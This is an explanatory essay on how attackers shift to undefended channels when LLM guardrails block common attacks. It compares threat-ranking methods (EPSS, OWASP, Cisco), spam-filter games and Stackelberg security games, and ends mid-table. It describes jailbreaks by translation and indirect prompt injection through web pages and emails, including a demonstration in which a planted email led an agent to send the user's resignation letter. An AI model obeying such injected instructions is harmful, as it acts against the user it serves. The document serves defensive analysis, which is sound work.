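# How attackers move to undefended channels when guardrails block common attacks

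## Guardrails, attack channels and the choice of what to defend first

A large language model (LLM) is a program that responds to ordinary language with text or, when it works as an agent, with actions such as sending an email or editing a file. Companies that run LLMs add guardrails, which are filters, classifiers or trained refusals meant to stop an AI system from following harmful or hostile input. Developers often build guardrails against the attacks they see most. When a guardrail blocks an attack, some attackers disguise the same attack differently, send it by another route or turn to another system. Displacement, a term from criminology, is a change of method, route or target that an attacker makes because a defence blocked the earlier one. A count of past attacks may be the best guide to what to defend next if displacement is rare, but it is a poor guide if displacement is common.

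### Where guardrails sit

A guardrail can check what goes into a model, check what comes out, or form part of the model itself. Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, has all three kinds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that block an exchange when the request or the output looks like dangerous hacking. Anthropic also trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and it analyses patterns of misuse after the fact. An input filter has to judge a request without seeing the model's answer. A trained refusal is part of the model's own behaviour, so whatever confuses the model can defeat it. Developers also can't assume that the layers fail independently. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, warn that LLM-based detectors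 may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests Jev, a filter that scores every prompt for harmfulness, and gives separate counts for each layer of defense. Jev blocks prompts that score above an upper threshold, and for those in a middle band it also checks the model's answer. Without Jev, the model answered 349 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. With Jev, 517 of the 520 never reached the model. Jev also stopped 181 of the 200 unsafe prompts in another set, XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts worded to resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about killing a Python process. Refusals of these harmless prompts rose from 3 (1.2%) without Jev to 27 (10.8%) with it, and 24 of the 27 came from Jev.

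Engineers judge a detector by its false negative rate, the share of attacks it misses, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. AdvBench requests are undisguised, so Jev's low false negative rate on them applies only to people who do not try to hide what they want.

### Channels and methods

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. It usually comes from the system's own user, who wants something the developer has forbidden. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that a model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. Injection works because an LLM takes in data and instructions as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch of authority,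 since the author of a web page is entitled to decide what the page contains but not what a visitor's assistant does next.

A channel is a route by which an attacker's input reaches a system. A plain chatbot has few, chiefly the text box and, if it accepts pictures, the image upload. An agent has many more. For an agent that operates a web browser, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails and their attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media and any web page. Agents that write software also read files, configuration settings, terminal output and the products of earlier builds. *INFUSE* (2026) points out that two established tests of web agents include none of these. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi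 and Tang, 2026) notes that a malicious entry there can affect later sessions.

A method is a way of disguising or framing an attack within a channel. Suppose a user types a forbidden request in English, gets a refusal, and types it again in a language that was rare in the model's safety training. The user has changed the method but not the channel, because both requests arrive through the text box. Vassilev and colleagues list translation as a known technique and explain that it works when the model understands a language that its safety training didn't cover.

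An attacker who plants instructions on web pages might email the same instructions to the user once the agent's developer starts screening pages. In a demonstration by OpenAI, an LLM trained to find prompt injections placed an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it read the email and sent the resignation.

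An attacker who changes method still has to get past the same guardrail, which the developer can retrain on the new method, but one who changes channel may not face a guardrail. Not every channel is useful or available to every attacker, though. Someone who wants forbidden instructions for their own use gains little by emailing a stranger's agent, and someone who wants to corrupt a company's shared documents first needs a way to write to them. Natanzi and Tang therefore classify attackers by what they can reach, separating those who can only send prompts from those who control outside content.

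Filtering has limits even within one channel. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective injections now read like ordinary office correspondence, and that filters between an agent and the outside world usually miss them. Detecting such a message is about as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it would need. OpenAI therefore also limits what a deceived agent can do.

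### Why defenders count

No team can guard everything equally. Each new attack takes staff time. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google's staff reproduce each one, check it for duplicates, categorize it and find it an owner. Classifiers that run on every request use computing power. Users also tolerate only so many false alarms, and guardrails quickly reach that limit. After researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks this one technique in over 99% of cases but also leads to more wrongly flagged requests during routine coding. In biology, the company had gone further, launching the model with nearly all queries blocked and passed to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update two months later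 cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests.

Teams therefore have to rank threats, and the easiest way is by how often each attack has turned up, which is called frequency-based prioritisation. Conventional computer security has a well-developed version of it. The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques, and its *Top ATT&CK Techniques* starts from the premise that "defending against all ATT&CK techniques is simply not practical". It ranks techniques by prevalence, by whether many attacks pass through them, and by whether defenders can act against them. Microsoft's account of the method defines prevalence as frequency of use over time. The prevalence figures came from 1.1 million recorded encounters with 184 techniques between April 2019 and July 2021.

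Nobody has a comparable record for LLMs. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranked prompt injection first on its LLM list for the third year running. Yet recorded incidents are relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Cyber Security News reports that about 75% of the ranking's weight came from a vote among practitioners and 25% from data on 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

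Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks scores how much further a technique takes an attacker than existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it needs and how easily others can find it. Effort and ease of discovery help forecast how many people will use a technique, but the scale doesn't include how often attackers have used it. Counting past attacks gives the attack distribution, which is the share of all attacks in a given period that used each channel and method.

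### Hazards that react and hazards that do not

Counting past incidents is a good way to decide what to protect first when the threat is fire or disk failure. If one model of hard disk fails twice as often as another, an operator can sensibly back up the worse model first, and the other disks will keep failing at the same rate as before. Likewise, a warehouse can put sprinklers where most fires have started without causing more fires elsewhere. Past frequency can still mislead when the sample is small or conditions change, but acting on it does not make it misleading.

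An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, so the frequency of past attacks no longer predicts the frequency of future ones. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, contrast such attackers with earthquakes and tornadoes, which do not respond to defences. In their example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they would probably fail, and carries out the middle one. The two attacks the experts ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. The same ranking can also be self-fulfilling, because a different attacker who is unsure what will work may pick whatever the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed.

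These constructed cases show only that a ranking can defeat itself, not that rankings usually do. They also assume that the attacker knows the defender's analysis. For LLMs, that assumption matters less than it seems to, because an attacker can learn most of what they need by trying something and getting a refusal. The best way to allocate resources also depends on the type of threat. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) found that a defender does best to concentrate resources against chance and spread them against a strategic opponent.

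Suppose a service receives 900 typed attacks a month, and half succeed. A new text filter cuts the success rate to 10%, so 360 attacks that would have worked now fail. If all 360 of those attackers try again by email, where 60% of attempts succeed, 216 get through and the filter has prevented only 144 successes overall. In general, if a guardrail newly blocks *B* attacks, a share *d* of those attackers moves to another channel, and a share *s* of the movers succeeds, the guardrail prevents *B*(1 − *ds*) successes. Disk failures and fires don't switch channels, so for them *d* is zero. If a successful email attack does twice the damage of a typed one, the filter in this example increases total harm, because it prevents 360 typed successes but leads to email attacks that do as much damage as 432 typed ones.

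### Spam as the main comparison

LLM guardrails are only a few years old, and companies publish little about the attacks that reach them. The similar contest between spammers and email filters has a much longer record. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) dates Microsoft's work on filters that learn from examples to 1997. Ten years later, the company's Hotmail service was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good mail, and researchers had shared tests for comparing filters. Spammers were in it for money and bought what they needed, including hijacked home computers that one supplier rented out at $3 a month each. They dropped techniques that filters caught and made more use of those that still worked.

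The comparison with spam has a weakness, because spammers depend on volume and some attackers need only one success. A spammer sends tens of millions of messages and earns money from the few that people answer, so a filter that blocks 99% of them takes away most of the income. At the same block rate, an attacker who keeps trying will probably get through, since 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may suspend the account long before the hundredth, but a block rate that would ruin a spammer may still not stop someone who wants one company's files.

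A single successful attack can also do a lot of harm. *AgentCanary* (2026) notes that an attacker has to poison a shared web page or document only once, after which the instruction can take effect on every agent that reads it. Likewise, an attacker would need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for most harmful requests in a domain, only once, though Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 at the end of June 2026. Under Anthropic's severity scale, a single output can be serious enough to require a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

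Some attacks on LLMs are different. When Google searched an archive of the public web for prompt injections in 2026, it found sites with hidden text telling AI assistants to recommend their business over others. It also found a few crude attempts to steal data. The hidden recommendations depend on volume, much like spam, so the comparison should hold up well for them.

Records of spam and prompt injection also differ, because spam that gets past a filter reaches a person who can report it, while an injected instruction goes to the agent and the user may never see it. Google chose to study the public web because it is easy to observe, and its archive left out most social media. Defenders therefore know more about attacks on LLMs when those attacks come through channels that are easy to observe.

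### Three views

Some people would defend against the common attacks first, because they expect most attackers to keep using easy, familiar methods, so that stopping these prevents most of the harm. Others plan for the attacker's best reply, meaning the attack that benefits the attacker most given the defences in place, because they expect attackers to find any channel left undefended. A third group accepts that guardrails push attacks into other channels, but expects only some attacks to move and the switch to take effort and resources, so that a guardrail keeps much of its value even when some attackers get round it.

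Much of the disagreement is about facts. The number of attackers who move matters because a guardrail is worth far less if 90% of the attackers it blocks switch to another channel than if 90% give up. Their speed matters too, since a filter that holds for a year rather than a week gives its makers time to guard the next channel. The skill and money needed to move determine who can do it, perhaps leaving only skilled and well-funded attackers. Defenders also need to know whether records of past attacks show where attackers will move. If nobody has attacked a channel, the records show zero attacks whether attackers can't use it or haven't yet needed to.

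## The case for defending against the most common attacks first

A careful supporter of this view ranks attacks by expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success. Suppose a company's agent faces 1,000 copied jailbreaks a month, of which 5% succeed and cost $200 each. It also faces two custom-made injections a month, of which half succeed and cost $5,000 each. The jailbreaks do $10,000 of damage a month and the injections $5,000, so the company should work on the jailbreaks first. If a successful injection cost $20,000, the injections should come first.

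Defenders can measure frequency better than the other two numbers, success rate and damage. They can test how often an attack succeeds, but the result depends on the testers' skill, and they can only guess at the damage from an attack that has never worked. Frequency here has to mean the number of attempts, because a team that already blocks most attempts will record few successes and could wrongly conclude that its guardrail is unnecessary.

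Filters for rare attacks also raise more false alarms for each attack they catch, because a filter can flag harmless requests whether or not anyone uses the attack it is designed to detect. Suppose a filter catches every attack of one kind and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. If 10,000 requests in a million are attacks, it raises about one false alarm for each attack it catches. If only ten are attacks, it raises about a thousand. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes this constraint on guardrails built at the technology company Cisco, where attacks make up a small share of traffic and customers need very low false positive rates.

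### The flaws that attackers ignore

The best evidence that attackers use few of the options open to them comes from conventional software. Researchers and companies published 25,068 new security flaws in 2022, and most organisations fix only a small part of their backlog each month. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) compared the 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022 with six and a half years of records from four networks of attack sensors. Attackers had tried to exploit 12,243 of them, or 6.4%.

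Other estimates are lower, such as the 2% cited in *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024). The share depends on how long and how widely researchers look. The sensors mostly recognise known attack patterns, so they miss some exploitation. But even if they missed half of the exploited flaws, attackers would still have left 87% alone. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because 24,133 of the flaws had public exploit code, and at least 49% of those never showed up in the sensor records.

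A defender who knew which flaws attackers would choose could skip most of the work of fixing flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free service from an international association of security teams, is designed to predict those choices. Its first version, which Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) described in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, used 16 facts about a flaw to estimate the chance that someone would exploit it within a year of its disclosure. The third version uses 1,477 facts, including the flaw's age, the software's vendor and whether exploit code is public, to estimate the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. It updates the estimate daily.

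Such a forecast can go wrong by sending defenders to fix flaws that nobody attacks, or by missing flaws that somebody does. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) calls the share of prioritised flaws that attackers exploit "efficiency", and the share of exploited flaws that the defender prioritised "coverage". Jacobs and colleagues report that the third version of EPSS scored 0.779 on a measure that combines the two, up from 0.429 for the second version, where a perfect forecast scores 1. They also found that patching by EPSS took one-eighth of the effort of a comparable strategy based on the industry's standard severity scores. Those scores describe how bad a flaw could be, and the widely published part of them doesn't change when someone releases an exploit.

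EPSS estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited, which is only part of expected harm. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that it doesn't estimate the damage from an exploit or account for an organisation's own protections. A flaw with a 2% chance of exploitation in a hospital's patient records system may deserve attention before one with a 50% chance in a test machine.

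The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a simpler list of flaws that attackers have already used, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The data for the third version of EPSS included 866 entries from it. Fixing only those flaws would be manageable, but it would leave open more than nine in ten of the flaws that the sensors detected under attack. Jacobs and colleagues note that the catalogue doesn't make clear when the attacks happened or how long they lasted. They still use it as an input because past attacks may help predict future ones.

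### Why attackers reuse what works

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users seem to come through each year unharmed even though many have poor security. If one weak point were enough to attract an attack, far more people would suffer losses. Florêncio and Herley argue that someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit across all of them. For example, a thief who knows the name of a person's dog can occasionally get into that person's bank account. But suppose each name costs $1 to find, and one name in 10,000 opens an account worth $2,000. A million names would cost $1 million and bring in $200,000, so the thief would lose $800,000.

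Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, apply similar reasoning to the timing of new attacks. An exploit costs a lot to build but little to keep running. If it works on a share *θ* of *N* machines and owners patch at a rate *λ*, then *Nθe*<sup>−*λt*</sup> machines are still vulnerable after time *t*. The attacker earns less as this number falls, and builds a new exploit only when the old one no longer brings in enough.

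In the model, a new exploit adds income only from machines that the old one could never reach. A second exploit for the same version of a program reaches the same machines, so it adds nothing. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and wait a long time before switching to a new one. Many of these attackers buy or rent exploits from a shared pool instead of writing their own.

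To test this, Allodi and colleagues used records from the security company Symantec that covered more than a million computers for up to three years each. They paired earlier and later attacks and checked whether both used the same flaw. Same-flaw pairs were the most common in all four software categories. A later attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days, and at 1,000 days about 20% of attacks still used the same exploit.

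The clearest exception involved two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer. The code for one exploit was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second took almost no work to make. This fits the model, in which attackers delay because new exploits take a lot of work.

The study's records don't identify attackers, so the two attacks in a pair may come from unrelated people. Its statistical model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit. A shortage of people able to write exploits could produce the same pattern, although Allodi and colleagues think the number of competing sellers counts against this. They also leave out attackers who pick a few valuable targets and prepare for each one. These attackers are a small fraction of the total, but a ranking by expected harm has to include them because each success may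 do so much damage.

### How LLM defenders rank threats now

Without sensor records like those behind EPSS, LLM defenders have to rely more on published reports and judgement. Swanda and colleagues describe how Cisco does this. They assume that no one can predict exactly which attacks will appear, so they concentrate on those "more likely to be observed".

Each night, Cisco's system collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports, and removes duplicates. It compares each report with a list of priorities that staff have set for particular models and attack techniques. Indirect prompt injection ranks high on that list because it is frequent and can do serious damage. The system then scores the report:

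*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

*T* is the priority of the technique, *M* is the priority of the models it affects, *S* is the credibility of the source and *E* is ease of implementation. *E* combines how easy and likely the attack is with how readily Cisco can build a defence, which is easier if, for instance, a dataset of examples already exists. The result ranges from 0 to 5.

Reports above a threshold go to human analysts, and the rest go into an archive. An LLM drafts a summary of the attack, including how often it reportedly succeeds, and an analyst corrects it. If the attack has recognisable wording, an analyst writes a signature, a rule that matches patterns in text. Cisco tests the signature on stored prompts to see whether it would block legitimate ones, then releases it to customers gradually. Meanwhile, engineers apply the new technique to a large set of harmful requests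 and use the results to train a classifier, which should recognise more variants than the signature. Releasing a new classifier takes days to weeks because it can change what gets blocked in unexpected ways. Staff then review what the guardrails caught and missed.

The formula gives familiar attacks higher scores. Suppose a preprint with a credibility score of 1 describes a technique that already has the top priority of 5, and *M* and *E* are both 4. The report scores 3.3. If the technique is new, it isn't on the priority list, and *T* drops to the lowest score. With a *T* of 0 and everything else unchanged, the report scores 1.7. Cisco also gives preprints low credibility because they lack peer review and are sometimes theoretical, so a new attack that first appears in one loses points on both *T* and credibility. Analysts can correct this by adding sources by hand and setting temporary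 priorities for 30, 60 or 90 days. Swanda and colleagues don't report whether the attacks that scored highest later became the most common.

OWASP's list for LLM applications relies even more on judgement, since practitioners' votes count for far more than the incident data. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the software security company ReversingLabs that this was the first time the project had enough data to matter. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. The project leaders kept the data's weight low enough that one unusual year couldn't outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners, but high enough to move a risk up or down the list where the votes and the data differed sharply.

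Practitioners' votes and incident data differed most on misinformation, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the votes and near the top in the data, and it ended up seventh. It mostly comes from a model's own errors, though, rather than from an attacker who could change tactics in response to a defense. The votes and data agreed most clearly on excessive agency, which means giving an LLM more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. It rose from sixth place to third.

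Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten if the ranking had been based on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend heavily against it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. If that is right, prompt injection would still rank high by attempted attacks, and a ranking by recorded successes would encourage teams to drop defenses that work. The low count alone can't confirm this explanation, because it would also be low if few people were attempting prompt injection.

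### When the easy attacks stop working

The main objection to this view is that the software evidence comes from attackers who still had easy options. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that owners can take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable machines. At that pace, an exploit still works on 10% of its targets after six months and 1% after a year. A guardrail that blocks 99% of a jailbreak's uses on its first day removes as much of the attacker's opportunity as a year of patching. Attackers' reuse of old exploits that still worked is therefore weak evidence of what they do after such a sudden loss.

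The research on work-averse attackers itself gives some reason to expect them to move to undefended channels. An earlier study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit lasted about two years before a new one replaced it. How often new exploits appeared depended on how often the software was updated, rather than on how much time had passed. Attackers seem to have built new exploits when updates made the old ones less useful.

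Blocking a jailbreak also differs from patching a program. In the 2021 model, attackers can no longer exploit a patched machine, which is reasonable if the owner installs a new version that fixes several flaws at once. But Allodi and colleagues suggest that a defender could instead leave the program unpatched and filter out only the exploit in use. This is good advice for one company, because mass attackers won't build a new exploit just to reach its machines. If every company followed it, attackers would stop earning money from the first exploit and would have a reason to build a second, since all the machines would still be open to it. A guardrail on a popular LLM is closer to the case where every company filters, since it blocks one method for every user and may leave others open. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions would need revision if defenders widely adopted filters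 that could catch every variant of an attack.

New attacks on LLMs may also be easier to develop than new software exploits. Some require an attacker to train a separate model, which takes skill and computing power. Others need only a prompt template, and rewording one is more like rearranging the Internet Explorer code than finding a new flaw. When an attack is easier to change, defenders can count less on attackers to keep using the old version.

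Supporters of defending against common attacks first can reply that a ranking can be updated. EPSS moved from forecasts for the first year after disclosure to 30-day forecasts that change daily, and Cisco collects new reports every night. In the earlier example of a text filter, 216 attacks a month got through by email instead. About 650 of these attacks succeed if the service takes three months to notice the change and block them, compared with about 50 if it takes a week.

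Fast updates also make new attacks less profitable. If an exploit costs $10,000 to build and earns $500 a day, its maker needs 20 days to break even and loses money if a defender blocks it within a week. The defender doesn't have to foresee the attack, but someone has to notice it before it can be blocked, and EPSS can score only flaws that are already public.

Blocking the most common attacks first, then updating the defenses as attackers adapt, works best against attacks that take a lot of work to develop and earn a little from each of many victims. It works less well when one success does most of the damage, because an update a week later doesn't help the first victim. It also works less well when changing the attack takes five minutes, because an attacker whose prompt is blocked after a week loses very little work and can write another.

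## The case for defending against the attacker's best reply

Even if defenders update a ranking of past attacks quickly, they are still responding to attacks that have already happened. They can instead judge a guardrail by the attacks people will make once it is in place, regardless of how common those attacks were before. For each possible set of defences, the defender works out which attack would then benefit the attacker most, and chooses the set under which that attack does the least harm.

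### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a spammer and the maker of a filter. The paper starts from naive Bayes, which was then the standard kind of spam filter. A naive Bayes filter scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores and flags the message if the total passes a threshold.

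A spammer who knows the scores can look for the cheapest changes that bring a message's total below the threshold. Changes cost the spammer money because a message without its sales pitch sells less. If the cheapest changes that work cost more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer has no reason to make them.

The filter's maker can work out the same disguises in advance. When an innocent-looking message arrives, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages whose easiest disguise would produce this message. It then compares the total with the probability that a legitimate sender wrote the message.

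Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In the simplest version, the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer added any words, and all 481 afterwards. The improved filter missed 93 of the disguised messages. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

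The improved filter also raised slightly fewer false alarms, with none in the word-adding test against the ordinary filter's two. Spammers in the model rarely send a message undisguised if a disguise would get it through, so an undisguised message with a few suspicious words is more likely to be legitimate than it first appears.

In a longer simulation, the spammer and the filter took turns adapting. The spammer added words that the current filter treated as innocent, and the next filter learned to treat them as signs of spam. When the spammer dropped those words, the following filter learned to treat them as innocent again, so the spammer could reuse them. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. This is a problem for defenders who rely on retraining on recent attacks. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for tracking gradual change in data don't solve it, because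 they don't account for changes that the filter itself causes.

But their figures assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows exactly how the filter scores words. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call this perfect knowledge unrealistic. The simulated spammer also used precisely the disguises the improved filter expected, so a real spammer would probably get more than 93 messages through.

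Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, tested a similar idea on mail that real people had sent over several years. In their model, the filter's maker commits to a filter and the senders then alter their mail. If *w* stands for the filter's settings, the maker chooses *w* to minimise

*L*<sub>filter</sub>(*w*, *D*\*(*w*))

where *D*\*(*w*) is the altered mail that costs the senders least, given *w*. The senders' costs include both having mail blocked and having to change it. This differs from assuming that senders want to hurt the filter as much as possible. A fraudster wants money, and the provider's losses matter to the fraudster only where they bring some in.

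For each of four mail collections, Brückner and Scheffer trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest mail, then tested it on 20 batches of later mail. On three of the collections, the best filters that allowed for the senders' response beat ordinary filters. On the fourth, which covered about three months, these filters had no significant advantage, probably because the mail had hardly changed.

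The most successful of these filters did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, in 57 of the 80 batches and significantly worse in five. It also beat a filter designed for the most damaging possible senders in 48 batches and lost to it in nine. Defenders can therefore lose accuracy by assuming an opponent more hostile than the real one.

The results show that a filter does better on future mail if its maker allows for deliberate changes by spammers, though this advantage shrank as the filters got more training mail. The results are not evidence that spammers make their best reply, because no sender in these collections had seen the filters in the test.

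### Guards who commit first

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other side sees it before choosing its own. Security researchers use these games to decide where to put guards when there are more targets than guards. An attacker who watched for a few weeks would learn a fixed schedule and strike an unguarded target. The defender therefore commits to a probability of guarding each target and draws each day's schedule at random, so the attacker can learn the probabilities but not the schedule for a given day.

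Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, write the attacker's expected payoff from target *i* as

*U<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>P<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − *x<sub>i</sub>*)*R<sub>i</sub>*

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that a guard covers the target, *P<sub>i</sub>* is the penalty for getting caught and *R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for success. An attacker who gains 8 points for success and loses 3 for getting caught will average 1.51 points per attempt if a guard covers the gate 59% of the time. A perfectly rational attacker calculates this average for every target and picks the target with the highest one. Guarding that target more helps the defender only until another becomes equally attractive, so a good defence often leaves several targets tied.

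Security agencies have used these methods. According to Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009), in *Security Applications*, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a Stackelberg system since August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Federal Air Marshals Service began piloting another in October 2009. The airport police reported more arrests for drugs and concealed firearms, but this is weak evidence about the system's effect on terrorists. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that such systems are hard to evaluate, partly because agencies keep their data secret and can't ethically give some passengers worse protection for an experiment.

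A guardrail is like a guard schedule in that the developer releases it first and attackers can then probe it. Attackers may learn only part of how it works, but in some games this doesn't change what the defender should do. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that in one class of security games, the best strategy against an attacker who can observe the defences is also an equilibrium strategy against one who can't. In that class, a guard who can cover a set of targets must also be able to cover any subset of it, a condition that guardrails may not meet.

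### Dividing a budget among three channels

Suppose attackers reach an agent through typed text (80% of recorded attacks), web pages (15%) and email (5%). With no defences, these attacks succeed at rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. Spending a fraction *x* of the budget on a channel multiplies the success rate of attacks through it by (1 − 0.9*x*), so spending everything on typed text cuts that channel's rate from 0.6 to 0.06. The average success rate depends on whether attackers keep to their old channels or all move to the one that now works best.

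| Budget split (text / web / email) | Success rates by channel | Average if nobody moves | Average if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.06, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.143 | 0.50 |
| 78 / 22 / 0 | 0.18, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.224 | 0.40 |
| 48 / 35 / 17 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

If attackers don't switch channels, the whole budget should go to typed text, because the same spending prevents over six times as many successful attacks there as on web pages. The average success rate is then 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.143. But attackers who do switch will go to web pages, where half of attacks succeed.

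The defender has to spend about 22% of the budget on web pages to make them no more attractive than email, since 0.5(1 − 0.9*x*) = 0.4 when *x* is about 0.22. Spending more on web pages alone wouldn't stop attackers who switch channels, because they would use email. Beyond that point, the defender has to protect both, and can keep lowering the best available success rate until all three channels have the same rate, *v*. A channel with an undefended success rate of *p* needs a share (1 − *v*/*p*)/0.9 of the budget to reach *v*. The three shares add up to 1 when *v* = 0.34, which gives the 48/35/17 split.

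Now let a share *m* of all attackers choose the channel that works best, while the rest stay in the old 80/15/5 proportions. The average success rates for the three splits are:

- 100/0/0: 0.143 + 0.357*m*
- 78/22/0: 0.224 + 0.176*m*
- 48/35/17: 0.34, whatever *m* is

The first two are equal when 0.081 = 0.181*m*, or *m* ≈ 0.45, and the second and third are equal at *m* ≈ 0.66. Putting everything into typed text is best if fewer than about 45% of attackers move. The 78/22/0 split is best from there to about 66%, and the 48/35/17 split, which makes the success rates even, is best above that. Every quantity here is linear, so no other split beats the best of these three at any value of *m*.

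The defender needs only a rough estimate of *m*, but a bad estimate in either direction lets more attacks succeed. If the defender spends everything on typed text and every attacker moves, the attack success rate is 0.50 instead of 0.34. If the defender chooses the 48/35/17 split and no attacker moves, the rate is 0.34 instead of 0.143, a slightly larger increase. The case for planning around the best reply thus depends on estimates of how many attackers move, which the next section examines. The example also assumes that each additional unit of spending on a channel is equally effective. If returns diminish, spreading some of the budget across channels may be worthwhile even when no attacker moves.

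### When the threat depends on the defence

A careful supporter of defending against common attacks first would multiply attempts by success rate and damage. This is also a standard method in counter-terrorism, where analysts write it as risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argues that a government can't use this formula to work out how best to divide its defences.

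One reason is that the threat to each channel changes when the defences change. With equal damage in every channel, the formula gives typed text a risk score of 0.48, web pages 0.075 and email 0.02. A defender who spends everything on typed text and doesn't update the threat figures will expect total risk to fall from 0.575 to 0.143. If every attacker moves to another channel, total risk falls only to 0.50.

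Threat and vulnerability can also be correlated. Suppose a building's alarm is off on half of all nights, and a burglar always gets in when it is off. If the burglar comes on exactly those nights, the probability of a burglary is 0.5 a night, but multiplying the average threat (0.5) by the average vulnerability (0.5) gives only 0.25. A second building that faces an attempt on 60% of nights, each with a 60% chance of success, scores 0.36. The formula therefore rates the second building as riskier, even though the first has more burglaries. A defender could avoid the error by measuring vulnerability only on nights when burglars come, but tests on random nights won't give that figure.

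An attacker may also learn something before choosing. In an example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000 or from each to 200,000. Under the formula, the defender should protect against B, since an attacker with the same information would choose it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, the attacker will use B when it will and try A otherwise. Protecting against only B then leads to 180,000 expected deaths, compared with 144,000 if the defender protects against both.

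Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities that could be true, given what attackers might know, and choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. If the attacker can research both attacks A and B, and prefers A when both would work, defending against B alone leads to 342,000 expected deaths, compared with 144,000 for defending against both. Defending against B alone is better only if the attacker can't learn much, in which case it leads to 60,000 expected deaths instead of 120,000.

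Past attack records can even point to the wrong defence. In another of their constructed examples, 46% of 1,100 attacks of type A succeeded, against 11% of 1,011 attacks of type B, so A looks like the greater weakness. But skilled attackers made nearly all their attempts with A and unskilled attackers made most of theirs with B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
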